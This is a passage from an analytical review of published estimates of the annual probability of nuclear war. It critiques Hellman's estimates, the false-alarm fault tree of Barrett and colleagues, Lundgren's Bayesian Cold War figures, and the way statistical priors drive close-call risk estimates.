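Hellman had no past cases to count for the third step, so he used estimates from the people who managed the crisis. These ran from Bundy's 1 percent to 50 percent, the upper end of Kennedy's estimate. Hellman raised the bottom of the range to 10 percent because Bundy and others who had felt safe didn't know how many nuclear weapons the Soviets had on or near Cuba. Besides the torpedoes on their submarines, the Soviets had nuclear weapons on the island for use against an invasion, including twelve short-range Luna rockets, each with a two-kiloton warhead, and cruise missiles that could have destroyed an aircraft carrier group. In September 1962 the Soviet defence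 ministry had drafted an order that would have let the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, use these weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The Soviet leadership considered sending the order during the crisis, but the defence minister persuaded his colleagues to hold it back, and Pliyev was ordered not to use nuclear weapons. Hellman thinks Pliyev could probably have fired them anyway.

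This is a good reason to think that an American invasion would have been far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers believed. It is weaker evidence about whether Kennedy would have invaded. His military chiefs and several senators pressed him to, and his staff prepared a version of his television address announcing air strikes. But he chose the blockade, and when a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba, he refused to retaliate, although he had earlier agreed to.

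Hellman wasn't sure he needed the fourth step. During the crisis Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests he was thinking of full-scale war when he gave his odds. If so, the third step already includes full-scale war. Hellman writes that he kept the fourth step so that nobody would think him alarmist.

The result was a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war each year. Hellman compares the danger to an ordinary person to living surrounded by 200 to 5,000 modern nuclear power plants, each with a chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001 percent a year. For a child born when he wrote, the lifetime risk was between 1.5 percent and one in three. Other causes of war raise the lifetime risk, which *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news article on his work, puts at 10 percent or more.

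Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it covers only crises over Cuba. Leaving out other causes does lower the estimate, but setting the probability of any step too high raises it. Using Bundy's 1 percent for the third step lowers the bottom of the range from 0.02 to 0.002 percent a year. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman recalls using a range of 1 to 50 percent for that step, but the published 0.02 percent is possible only if the lower end was 10 percent.

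### The coin on its edge

By 2021 Hellman wanted to settle a disagreement between two former American defence secretaries. James Schlesinger had said the country would need to rely on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara had said that doing so would destroy nations. To address this question, Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss, with tails meaning peace. If the coin had fallen straight onto tails every year, the record would be better evidence that it was weighted towards peace, as Schlesinger believed. A toss that wobbled on its edge before falling, as in 1962, is evidence for McNamara's view, and lesser incidents, as smaller wobbles, each add a little more.

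To use close calls in an estimate, an analyst has to judge how likely each one was to end in catastrophe. Hellman suggests about a 25 percent chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo, because one of the two officers in his account wanted to. In June 1999, at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an order from his American superior that he feared would start a fight with Russian troops. Since one of the two generals thought the order worth the risk, Hellman's first guess is a 50 percent chance that another officer in the British general's place would have obeyed. Each estimate rests on a sample of two people, and the B-59 sample is itself doubtful because the crew's accounts conflict.

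Hellman has since stopped multiplying the probabilities of steps to get his main estimate. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), written for the National Academies study, he instead rules out values that are ten times too high or too low. He credits the idea to James Scouras, an analyst at Johns Hopkins University, who warned him that a full risk assessment would need great care to keep out bias. Scouras also edited the volume that contains Hellman's 2021 chapter, and he concludes in its last chapter, *Reflections*, that none of the available methods, including probabilistic risk assessment, is "by itself a silver bullet".

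The upper end, 10 percent a year, is easy to rule out because the chance of sixty years without a nuclear war would then be less than one in 500. The lower end, 0.1 percent a year, is harder to rule out. Hellman argues that at that rate the world could expect to live with deterrence for about 1,000 years. If a crisis like the one in 1962 came once every 66 years, about fifteen would occur in that time, and he doubts that the world could survive so many. That leaves 1 percent as the nearest power of ten, which he takes to mean anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

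The argument against 0.1 percent depends on how dangerous each crisis would be. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) puts the chance that a crisis like 1962 would end in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 percent. But fifteen such crises in 1,000 years, at 10 percent each, would produce an average of 1.5 wars, or 0.15 percent a year. That is only slightly above the figure Hellman rejects and below his own range. To get 1 percent a year from such crises alone, two in every three would have to end in nuclear war. Even Kennedy's odds would give only 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year, and Bundy's would give 0.015 percent.

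Hellman would answer that 10 percent is his minimum and that lesser crises add to the total. He lists six from the two decades before 2021, from the attacks of September 2001 to Russian meddling in the 2016 American election, and suggests asking experts to rate how likely each was to escalate. Until someone does that, 1 percent is a reasonable figure for a person who already thinks the 1962 crisis was very dangerous, but the argument gives anyone else little reason to accept it.

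The geometric midpoint of Hellman's 2008 range was 0.1 percent, which he now calls too low. His newer estimate of 1 percent is higher because his method changed. It covers every cause of war, and he now aims for accuracy, whereas he once leaned towards low figures to avoid seeming alarmist. He also uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, so the newer estimate omits his fourth step. That matters when using his 1 percent to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, which depends mostly on the largest wars.

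He has some support for his 1 percent estimate. Over ten years he informally surveyed about 1,000 people, and the great majority agreed that 10 percent seemed too high and 0.1 percent too low. William Perry, another former defence secretary and a mathematician by training, told him in 2021 that he agreed with the estimate. But these people judged the same unobserved steps using much the same information, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

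Hellman raised his estimate sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He had compared the earlier risk to pulling the trigger in Russian roulette about once every fifteen years. In 2022 he wrote that the world was now pulling it about once for every year of the war, which is an annual risk of 17 percent. Three years into the war, nobody had used a nuclear weapon. The chance of that was 58 percent at his new rate, so it doesn't show that he was wrong. He offered no calculation for the new figure, which was a judgement about how dangerous the war was.

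### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the chance that American or Russian leaders would start a war by responding to a false alarm. Their calculation excluded deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and the events that could cause it branching out below. When several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies the rate of the first by the probabilities of the others. When any one of several events would be enough, the analyst adds their rates. Barrett and colleagues treat each type of alarm as a Poisson process with its own rate.

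An American alarm has to pass through three conferences before anyone can act on it:

1. One type of sensor, usually an infrared satellite, shows a possible launch. Officers call a Missile Display Conference and look for an explanation. Nearly all alarms end here.
2. A second type of sensor, usually radar, seems to confirm the launch. Officers call a Threat Assessment Conference and decide whether they have high or low confidence in the warning.
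3. If their confidence is high, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president and the defence secretary.
4. The president orders a launch, or waits.

Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's system works in roughly the same way. In these terms, the Petrov alarm stopped at a threat assessment, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 led to the equivalent of an attack conference, at which Yeltsin waited. They know of no American alarm that reached that stage.

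In a crisis, a warning needs fewer steps to reach top leaders. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, found that American warning officers gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Signs of attack from any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a signal from either satellites or radar would be enough. Officers also feared that a sensor's sudden failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis they would have treated it as a sign of attack.

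For this reason Barrett and colleagues count a low-level alarm in a crisis as a serious one if operators cannot explain it before the leaders' time runs out. If operators need y minutes on average to explain an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). When operators take 3.5 minutes on average and leaders have 20 minutes, which is about right for missiles flying from Russia to the United States, the chance is 0.3 percent. For a missile from a submarine off the American coast, the most likely decision time in a crisis is 3.25 minutes, and the chance is about 40 percent. Russian leaders facing a launch from a submarine nearby would have almost no time, so nearly every such alarm would count as serious.

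Barrett and colleagues ran two versions of this tree. In their main case, "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In "Safe Calm", they would launch in response to one only during a crisis between the two countries.

### Counts and guesses

The inputs differ greatly in quality.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year in each country | American counts, 1977–83 |
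| Serious alarms | None or two a year in each country | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain a low-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Studies from the 1980s |
| Time leaders have to decide | Almost none to about 25 minutes | A study from 1986 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban crisis |
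| Share of alarms that look like attacks by land-based missiles | Anything from 0 to 100% | Assumption |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false attack warning in calm times | One in three on average | One case, the 1995 rocket |
| The same chance in a crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

Only the alarm counts measure how often something happened. In the seven years for which figures exist, American officers held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, an average of one every two and a half days. At that rate, each country would have about eight in a three-week crisis. Serious alarms were much rarer, with two in each of three years and none in the other four.

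Even these numbers describe one country's system more than forty years ago. American commanders stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s, so nobody outside government can say whether they have risen or fallen. Barrett and colleagues applied them to Russia as well and assumed they had stayed much the same since the 1970s. They point out that surprising failures have continued. In October 2010, for example, 50 American land-based missiles lost contact with their controllers for 45 minutes.

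The crisis rate is based partly on a count of past crises. The most likely value, 2 percent, comes from counting Cuba in 1962 as the only real crisis in 50 years. The upper limit of 6 percent comes from counting all three of Hellman's initiating events as crises, and the lower limit of zero reflects the possibility that such crises ended with the Cold War. Barrett and colleagues thought the whole range was probably too high, since most of the years it was based on were during the Cold War. They added that relations could get worse again, which has happened since 2022.

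There is almost no evidence for the last step in the tree, a leader's decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues started with no view of the odds and adjusted for Yeltsin's decision to wait in 1995, which gave an average one-in-three chance that a leader would launch on a convincing false alarm in calm times. They had no cases to adjust for in a crisis, so that average stayed at one in two. They admit that this step may be where their method is weakest, since no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. One in three looks high for calm times, since Yeltsin seems not to have come close to launching. If the true figure were one in thirty, the average risk from calm periods would be a tenth as large.

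They recognised that such inputs could not support a single best estimate, so they gave each input a range. A computer drew values from the ranges 10,000 times and calculated the annual probability of war for each draw. They report the spread of the results and advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and overall trends.

### The results

In the main case the median was 0.9 percent a year. The mean was higher, at 2 percent, because a minority of draws gave very high figures. Ninety percent of the draws fell between 0.02 and 7 percent, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never launch in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent, and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.001 to 5 percent.

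Both 0.9 percent and 2 percent are therefore accurate figures to quote from this study. The mean is the better estimate of the chance of war in the coming year because it gives the high-risk draws their full weight. But it also depends most on those draws, and so on the guesses about what leaders would do.

Crises account for about half of the mean in the main case. At a rate of 2 percent a year and a length of about three weeks, the two countries would be in crisis only a little over 0.1 percent of the time. This is consistent with Hellman's view that much of the danger falls in a few short periods.

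Of all the inputs, the ones whose uncertainty mattered most were:

- the time leaders have to decide after a low-level alarm;
- the number of serious alarms a year;
- the share of alarms that look like attacks by land-based missiles;
- the chance that leaders launch.

Barrett and colleagues had counts for only the second of these. Their survey-based figures for nuclear terrorism were very uncertain, but this hardly mattered because, in their estimates, ordinary false alarms produced more than ten times as many mistaken attack conferences as terrorist explosions did.

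Halving the number of false alarms in the model cuts the risk by less than half. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that officers will promote a serious alarm to an attack conference from the number of past alarms they didn't promote. Fewer past alarms means less evidence that officers stop them, so the estimated chance of promotion rises and offsets part of the reduction in risk. That rise comes from estimating the chance from a short record, since halving the number of real false alarms would not make officers more likely to believe the rest.

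They also checked the model against history. The warning systems they describe had been in place for 37 years without a war, which rules out an annual probability above about 8 percent by the usual 95 percent standard. Their means of 1 and 2 percent are well below that limit, but so is 0.01 percent, and they concede that many readers would consider 8 percent too high a limit to be a very useful test.

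### Moving submarines and lowering alert

Barrett and colleagues could change one branch of the tree and see how much the risk fell. They tested two proposals from other analysts. Under the first, each country would keep its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Both countries' submarine missiles have the range for this. Under the second, which Pavel Podvig had suggested, each country would secretly take its forces off alert for part of the time. Neither side could then be sure when the other was off alert, so neither would have a safe moment to attack.

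| Median annual probability of war from a false alarm | Main case | If leaders launch only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| As things stood | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines reduces the risk by giving operators time to explain an alarm. Leaders would have 10 or 20 minutes to decide instead of almost none, and by then operators would have explained most alarms. In the main case some risk remains even if both countries move their submarines, mainly because serious alarms in calm times are a separate branch of the tree, which extra decision time doesn't change.

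The calculated effect of lowering alert levels follows almost entirely from Barrett and colleagues' assumption that a false alarm can't lead to a launch while forces are off alert. If both countries are off alert half the time, half of the alarms become harmless and the risk falls by half. The calculation can't show whether a leader who received a frightening alarm while forces were off alert would order them back on alert, or how the other side would react if it noticed.

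Each proposal could also raise other risks. A country that expected no attack from nearby submarines would be more exposed to a surprise attack from them, and moving the submarines helps only if the other side believes they have moved. If one side learned to detect when the other was off alert, it would know when to strike. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where Barrett and Baum did the work, said researchers should study how each measure affects other dangers, including deliberate nuclear war, before anyone recommends it.

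The comparison between versions of the model is still more trustworthy than the absolute figures. If the crisis rate is three times too high, the error is the same whether the submarines are near the coast or far away, so moving them away still reduces the risk in crises by about the same proportion. Short decision times would remain one of the main sources of danger even if the true risk were a tenth of the estimate.

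### Other paths, and how far the two estimates agree

Barrett and colleagues expected errors in both directions, because several of their inputs were probably too high but they had left out many ways for a war to begin by mistake. Barrett drew fault trees for two more such paths in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In one, a conventional war breaks out near Russia and draws in American forces. An American action, perhaps an air strike on a command post, crosses a threshold that Russia had not made clear. Russia replies with a small nuclear weapon, and the exchange escalates.

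The other tree concerns Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union developed in case an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, if sensors detect a nuclear explosion and contact with the leadership fails, an officer in a bunker can launch Russia's missiles without further orders. A terrorist bomb near Moscow could produce both signals, and so might a meteorite that struck during a communications failure. Western analysts disagree about how much of the system Russia ever put into service, so the probability of this path is hard to estimate.

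Barrett also gives a reason why Russian false alarms might have become more dangerous than the American counts suggest. In November 2015 Russia had only one working early-warning satellite, down from at least four shortly before. With so little coverage, operators would find it harder to check a suspicious signal from another angle and reassure their leaders that no attack was under way.

The 2013 study found its median of 0.9 percent roughly equal to Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and the part of their estimate that comes from crises is proportional to that rate. Both estimates also leave out a war between India and Pakistan, though Hellman warns that one could draw in the larger powers.

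The two figures also differ in scope, since Hellman's covers every cause of a major nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and the other covers only false alarms. If both were exactly right, false alarms would account for almost all of the danger. That is hard to believe, since Baum and colleagues' list has about twice as many cases of deliberate escalation as of false alarms. Hellman claims accuracy only to the nearest power of ten, so the estimates are compatible if the total risk is nearer to his upper limit of 3 percent, or if false alarms are less dangerous than the model implies.

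## A Bayesian estimate for the Cold War

Hellman and Barrett and colleagues began with how often crises or false alarms happen and multiplied from there. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, worked with individual incidents. He gave each one a weight, updated on the fact that no nuclear war followed, and calculated how likely the Cold War had been to end in one. He got 44 percent counting only the dangers that arose, and 61 percent allowing for others that might have arisen. Each figure is roughly the share of runs that would have ended in nuclear war if the Cold War could be run many times over.

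Lundgren's priors are beta distributions, which are easy to update. Each one works like a short imaginary record in which an event happened a times and failed to happen b times, so the estimated chance of the event is a / (a + b). Each real occasion then adds one to a if the event happens and one to b if it doesn't. Where he knew nothing, Lundgren followed a common convention and set both numbers at 0.5, which amounts to a single imaginary observation split evenly between the two outcomes. The estimate starts at 50 percent, and one uneventful occasion cuts it to 25 percent (0.5 / 2).

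Lundgren considered three routes to nuclear war: a crisis between governments, a mishap mistaken for an attack, and a conventional war between great powers. He left out terrorism, unauthorised launches, surprise attacks in calm times and leaders who had become irrational. On each route, a trigger has to happen first, and it then leads to war with some probability. He updated his estimates of how often triggers happen, but the chance that a trigger leads to war was his own judgement, which he kept fixed.

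### Crises

For the Cuban missile crisis, Lundgren averaged the midpoint of Kennedy's range, 41.7 percent, with Bundy's 1 percent to get 21.3 percent. He defined the trigger as a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and assumed it would have led to nuclear war half the time. The prior chance of the trigger therefore had to be 42.7 percent, which he represented as an imaginary record of 0.5 provocations in 1.17 crises (the article prints these two numbers the wrong way round). The real crisis passed without such a provocation, so the record became 0.5 in 2.17, or 23 percent. Half of that, 11.5 percent, is his revised chance that the crisis would have ended in nuclear war.

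He then assumed that all the other crises of the Cold War together were as dangerous as a second Cuban crisis. No major provocation happened in those either, and the combined chance of war from Cuba and the other crises came to 14.3 percent. He also treated the Cuban crisis as a series of minor provocations, such as the blockade and the shooting down of the American spy plane, any of which might have escalated. With the same 21.3 percent prior, the combined chance was 19.7 percent.

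The estimate drops steeply, from 21.3 to 11.5 percent, because the imaginary record of crises is so short. If Lundgren had given the average of Kennedy's and Bundy's odds the weight of ten crises, one peaceful outcome would have lowered it only to 19.4 percent. Kennedy's and Bundy's statements do not establish how much weight their odds deserve.

The average would also be close to half of Kennedy's figure however small Bundy's estimate was. If Bundy had said one in 1,000, the average would have fallen only from 21.3 to 20.9 percent. A geometric mean, which weights the two men's orders of magnitude equally, would be 6.5 percent, and Lundgren's update would lower that to about 5 percent.

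Bundy's odds also fit this calculation badly because he gave them 26 years after the crisis (Scouras, 2019, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*). To the extent that knowing the outcome lowered his estimate, the update counts the peaceful ending twice. Neither man knew about the danger aboard submarine B-59 when he gave his odds, though Scouras is unsure whether the knowledge would have changed them. He thinks one could still argue for either figure.

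### Mishaps

For the second route, Lundgren started from Phillips's twenty mishaps and assumed that the more secretive Soviet side had about as many. He added two Soviet episodes Phillips had left out, the Petrov alarm and the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. Then he rated each kind of mishap by how easily someone could have taken it for enemy action. An ordinary mishap counts as one unit of risk during a crisis and half a unit in calm times. An apparent missile attack counts as five, because leaders who plan to launch on warning have fifteen minutes or less to discover the error.

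| Kind of mishap | Number | Units each | Total units | Chance of war if leaders believe it | Units of war risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, during a crisis | 40 | 1 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Ordinary, in calm times | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Apparent missile attack | 8 | 5 | 40 | 13–76% | 21.4 |
| Total | 88 | | 100 | | 35.4 |

Of these numbers, only the eight apparent attacks come from particular incidents: the American false alarm of November 1979, the two of June 1980, the Petrov alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Able Archer, counted three times. Lundgren counts Able Archer three times because he thinks nervous leaders need less evidence to believe in an attack, and because the exercise was long. He gives its length as eleven days, about twice the usual figure. The other eighty mishaps are round numbers, ten on each side for each Cuba-sized crisis and as many again for calm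 times. The chances of war are his own estimates, from 76 percent for the 1979 alarm, when American screens showed a massive attack, down to 13 percent for the single Norwegian rocket.

Lundgren then estimated how often a unit of risk turns into a real mistake. The prior was 10 percent, or half a mistake in five units. Lundgren counted one mistake, the Petrov alarm, in the 100 units on record. Adding the two gives 1.5 mistakes in 105 units, or 1.4 percent.

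Excluding the Norwegian rocket incident, which happened after the Cold War, leaves about 35 units of war risk. At 1.4 percent each, the expected number of nuclear wars is about 0.5, and Lundgren calculates a 34.9 percent chance of at least one.

### The totals

Together, the 14.3 percent from crises and the 34.9 percent from mishaps give a 44.3 percent chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 1989, or 1.3 percent a year. Lundgren calls this the incurred risk because it covers only the crises and mishaps that took place.

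His second total, the expected risk, allows for the chance that there could have been more or fewer of them, or that they could have come at worse times. Timing matters because he thinks the danger rose once both sides felt pressure to launch on warning, which he dates from 1976. No crisis happened between then and the end of the Cold War. He estimates that a crisis like Cuba had a 14.1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war before 1976 and would have had a 36.9 percent chance afterwards. Allowing for these possibilities raises the mishap risk from 34.9 to 44.1 percent, while the crisis risk hardly changes, at 13.4 percent. The increase depends on both sides having been ready to launch on warning. It should be smaller if Soviet leaders planned to wait for warheads to land.

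The expected risk also includes the third route, conventional war. Lundgren used political scientist Jack Levy's dataset, which lists nine wars between 1495 and 1945 that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers. Two of them began in the last 80 or so peaceful years, so he took the rate without nuclear weapons to be 2.5 percent a year. He made no assumption about how well nuclear weapons deter such wars, so he started with an estimate of 50 percent effectiveness, which rose to 64.8 percent after 66 years without one. Even with that deterrence, he estimated a 26.2 percent chance of a great-power war in those years. He assumed a 65 percent chance that such a war would turn nuclear, and put the chance of nuclear war by this route at 19.2 percent.

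This part of the estimate has the least evidence behind it. The rate of wars in Levy's data ranged from 0.8 to 6 percent a year, depending on the 150-year period. Lundgren also concedes that he credits nuclear deterrence with all of the long peace. If trade, alliances or memories of 1945 had made great-power war less likely anyway, the danger from this route would be smaller.

With all three routes, the expected risk is 60.9 percent, or 2.1 percent a year. The annual figure is that high partly because Lundgren assigned all the risk of conventional war to the 44 years of the Cold War. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) lists the estimate as 1.4 percent a year, which spreads the same 60.9 percent over the full 66 years from 1945. Someone quoting an annual risk from Lundgren's article could therefore give 1.3, 1.4 or 2.1 percent.

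Lundgren asked whether nuclear weapons had done more good than harm. Without them, he would have expected 1.34 conventional world wars since 1945. With them, he expected 0.07 conventional wars and 0.61 nuclear ones, so the weapons prevented about two conventional wars for each nuclear war they risked. He thought the harm outweighed the benefit, because a nuclear war could easily be more than five times as destructive as a conventional one.

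### The Petrov alarm as a failure

The Petrov alarm affects the calculation more than any other incident. When Lundgren removed it, the chance that a unit of risk becomes a mistake fell from 1.4 to 0.5 percent, and the mishap risk for the Cold War fell from 34.9 to 14.6 percent. The effect is so large because he applied one rate to every mishap, so counting Petrov as a mistake also roughly triples the estimated danger of the swans over Turkey and the faulty chip of 1980. With the lower mishap risk, the total risk incurred drops from 44.3 to about 27 percent, or 0.7 percent a year. Keeping the alarm in the record as one that an officer correctly rejected gives nearly the same mishap risk, about 13 or 14 percent.

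Able Archer matters much less, even though it supplies about a third of the units of war risk. Removing it lowers the mishap risk only to 33.2 percent. The one mistake then makes up a larger share of the remaining units, so the estimated rate of mistakes rises and cancels most of the reduction.

Lundgren counts the Petrov alarm as a mistake because the Soviet system had failed. Its satellites raised a false alarm, which Petrov rejected largely on instinct and against standard procedure. But Lundgren defines the trigger on this route as a mistake that goes uncorrected until leaders decide whether to retaliate. Petrov corrected this one within minutes, and no leader had to decide anything, so by that definition the record contains no mistakes.

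If the definition were widened to include any alarm that only luck or instinct stopped, the chance that a mistake leads to war would have to be lower, because others above Petrov could still have caught the error. Lundgren puts that chance at 30 percent for this alarm. According to Chatham House, the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the Soviet command system ready to receive a launch order, but someone would still have had to give the order. Counting a partial failure as a complete one, and giving it the same odds of war, overstates the danger.

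The 14.6 percent isn't a measurement either. The record contains no mistakes, so the estimate is above zero only because the prior includes half a mistake. A prior that also started at 10 percent but had twice the weight, one mistake in ten units, would give roughly 25 percent. We can tell from the record that mistakes of this kind are rare, but not whether they happen once in 200 units of risk or once in 2,000.

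Graves depends even more on the Petrov alarm, because his model uses only that incident and the Cuban crisis. He expects one such event every 57 years and gives each an average chance of about 44 percent of causing a nuclear war, which treats the false alarm as no less dangerous than the Cuban crisis. He reports an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years, but these two inputs together imply about 27 percent.

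### How wide the range is

Each of Lundgren's estimates is the mean of a wide distribution.

| Route to nuclear war | Mean | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises (incurred) | 14.3% | 8.7% | 0.018–53.7% |
| Mishaps (incurred) | 34.9% | 32.5% | 3.5–78.3% |
| Conventional war | 19.4% | 13.1% | 0.035–66.6% |

He also tested his assumptions by halving or doubling seven of the inputs behind the 44.3 percent. With all seven set to the safer value, the total fell to 7.3 percent, and with all seven set to the more dangerous value, it rose to 91.2 percent. These totals imply annual risks of about 0.2 percent and more than 5 percent. The same test on the ten inputs behind the 60.9 percent gave a range from 16.4 to 94.7 percent. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but a factor of two is a small error for some of them. For example, if leaders took an ordinary mishap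 in a crisis to be a real threat, the chance that it would lead to war could as easily be 3 percent as 30.

Lundgren argues that readers should not pick whichever number they like from these ranges. If a forecaster predicts 70 degrees Fahrenheit for tomorrow, with an interval from 60 to 80, preferring 60 is not a reason to assume it. He holds that the best estimate, given his evidence and models, is the mean, not the median.

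He is right to prefer the mean, for the same reason as with the false-alarm model. But his distributions cover uncertainty about how often triggers happen, not about whether the Petrov alarm was a mistake or whether the 76 percent for the 1979 alarm should have been 10. To apply his rule consistently, he would have to average over those doubts too. Giving equal weight to the calculations with and without Petrov, for example, lowers the Cold War estimate from 44.3 percent to about 36 percent, or 1 percent a year. The comparison with weather also makes the estimate seem more reliable than it is, since forecasters can check their intervals against thousands of past days.

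Readers don't need new evidence to distrust Lundgren's figures, because one doubtful classification more than halves the result. He concludes that without further evidence there is no reason to think the figures "grossly incorrect", which wrongly puts the burden of proof on readers who doubt them.

### Reception and present use

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Lundgren's article. Baum and colleagues list it among the handful of earlier attempts to quantify the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, came nearest to assessing it. They placed it among simple models that extrapolate from historical data, and rated that group low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, and high only for ease of use. They didn't rate the article separately or discuss Lundgren's inputs.

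Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, earlier proposed ranking estimates by how arbitrary they are. Observed frequencies are the least arbitrary, followed by judgements with a clear method and plenty of evidence, and then intuitive guesses. Lundgren's work is hard to place on this scale because he combined an explicit method with many inputs that were one person's guesses.

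Others object to estimating the probability at all. The Brookings Institution's *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* recounts an exchange in which Pavel Podvig argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so expressing it as a probability is meaningless. Seth Baum answered that this criticism applies to counting past events, while Bayesian methods start with a subjective probability and update it. Lundgren's article supports both arguments. The Bayesian method produced a number where counting could not, but much of that number came from the subjective probabilities he started with.

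None of his annual figures describes the present, although they are sometimes used that way. Of the 100 units of mishap risk, 95 belong to the Cold War, and the Norwegian rocket accounts for the rest. On his figures, the rocket adds less than 1 percent to the chance of nuclear war over the 22 years after 1989, or about 0.04 percent a year, which is about a thirtieth of his Cold War average. The 0.04 percent is almost certainly too low, since he counted no crises in those years and governments may still be keeping later mishaps secret. But anyone who uses his Cold War average of 1.3 percent as today's background risk is assuming that the world is about as dangerous now as it was then.

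## Why more close calls hardly change the estimate

Phillips listed 20 mishaps, Baum and colleagues listed 60 incidents and Lundgren assumed 88 mishaps. In the simplest statistical treatment, finding more incidents in the archives hardly raises the estimate of nuclear risk. Each additional close call suggests that close calls are more common, but because it ended peacefully, it also suggests that each one is less likely to lead to catastrophe, and the two effects nearly cancel.

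This helps explain why people draw opposite lessons from the same history. In *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance*, published in October 2022, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated the odds of an imminent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. He multiplied a 30 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, an 80 percent chance that NATO would respond with a conventional strike on Russia, and a 70 percent chance that all-out nuclear war would follow. He set the last figure partly because the long history of near misses had convinced him that both countries were much worse at de-escalating than at escalating. Someone else could point out that all of those near misses ended in de-escalation.

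### How the number cancels out

Suppose k close calls happened in T years and none led to nuclear war. The rate of close calls is k/T a year. For the escalation probability, q, the simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. The chance of k peaceful endings in a row is (1 − q)ᵏ. Combining this with the uniform prior gives a posterior density of (k + 1)(1 − q)ᵏ, whose mean is 1/(k + 2). The estimated rate of war is therefore

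k/T × 1/(k + 2) = 1/T × k/(k + 2).

Unless k is small, the last fraction is close to one, so the estimate is close to 1/T. For T = 80, that is 1.25 percent a year.

| Close calls in 80 years | Close calls a year | Chance that each leads to war (uniform prior) | Annual risk (uniform prior) | Annual risk (Jeffreys prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.16 | 6.7% | 1.08% | 0.58% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 1.14% | 0.60% |
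| 60 | 0.75 | 1.6% | 1.21% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.62% |

The last column uses the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. It gives more weight to values of q near zero and near 100 percent, in proportion to 1/√(q(1 − q)). Its advantage over the uniform prior is that analysts get the same answer whether they work with odds or probabilities. Lundgren also used this prior where he knew nothing. It is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to the record. The posterior mean is 0.5/(k + 1), so the annual risk settles at about half of 1/T as k increases.

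An analyst can get the same figures without knowing of any close calls, by treating each of the 80 years since 1945 as one trial in which a nuclear war either happened or didn't. The uniform prior then gives an annual probability of 1 in 82, or 1.22 percent, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.62 percent. Applying this method to a longer list of incidents therefore gives, in effect, the same estimate as counting the years.

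In 2022, Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, criticised a group of forecasters for their estimate of the danger to London. In the discussion that followed, one reader did the same calculation with a list of 16 close calls since 1953. The reader estimated a 24 percent chance of another close call each year and a chance of about 6 percent that any one would end in a nuclear detonation, then multiplied them to get 1.4 percent a year. That is close to one divided by the 69 years covered, which is 1.45 percent.

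### The prior supplies the war

The uniform prior is equivalent to an imaginary record of two close calls, one of which led to war. That imaginary war stays in the calculation however many peaceful incidents an analyst adds, and the method spreads it over 80 years. The Jeffreys prior spreads half a war over the same period. A prior containing a tenth of a war would give an estimate of about 0.12 percent a year. A list of peaceful endings cannot show which fraction is right. Brookings makes this complaint more generally, arguing that nobody has a way to decide between subjective estimates.

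The uniform prior is also a strange starting point for close calls, and few people who have read about the swans over Turkey would choose it. Before the outcomes are known, it implies that half of the close calls will end in nuclear war, which means 30 wars from 60 incidents and 500 from 1,000.

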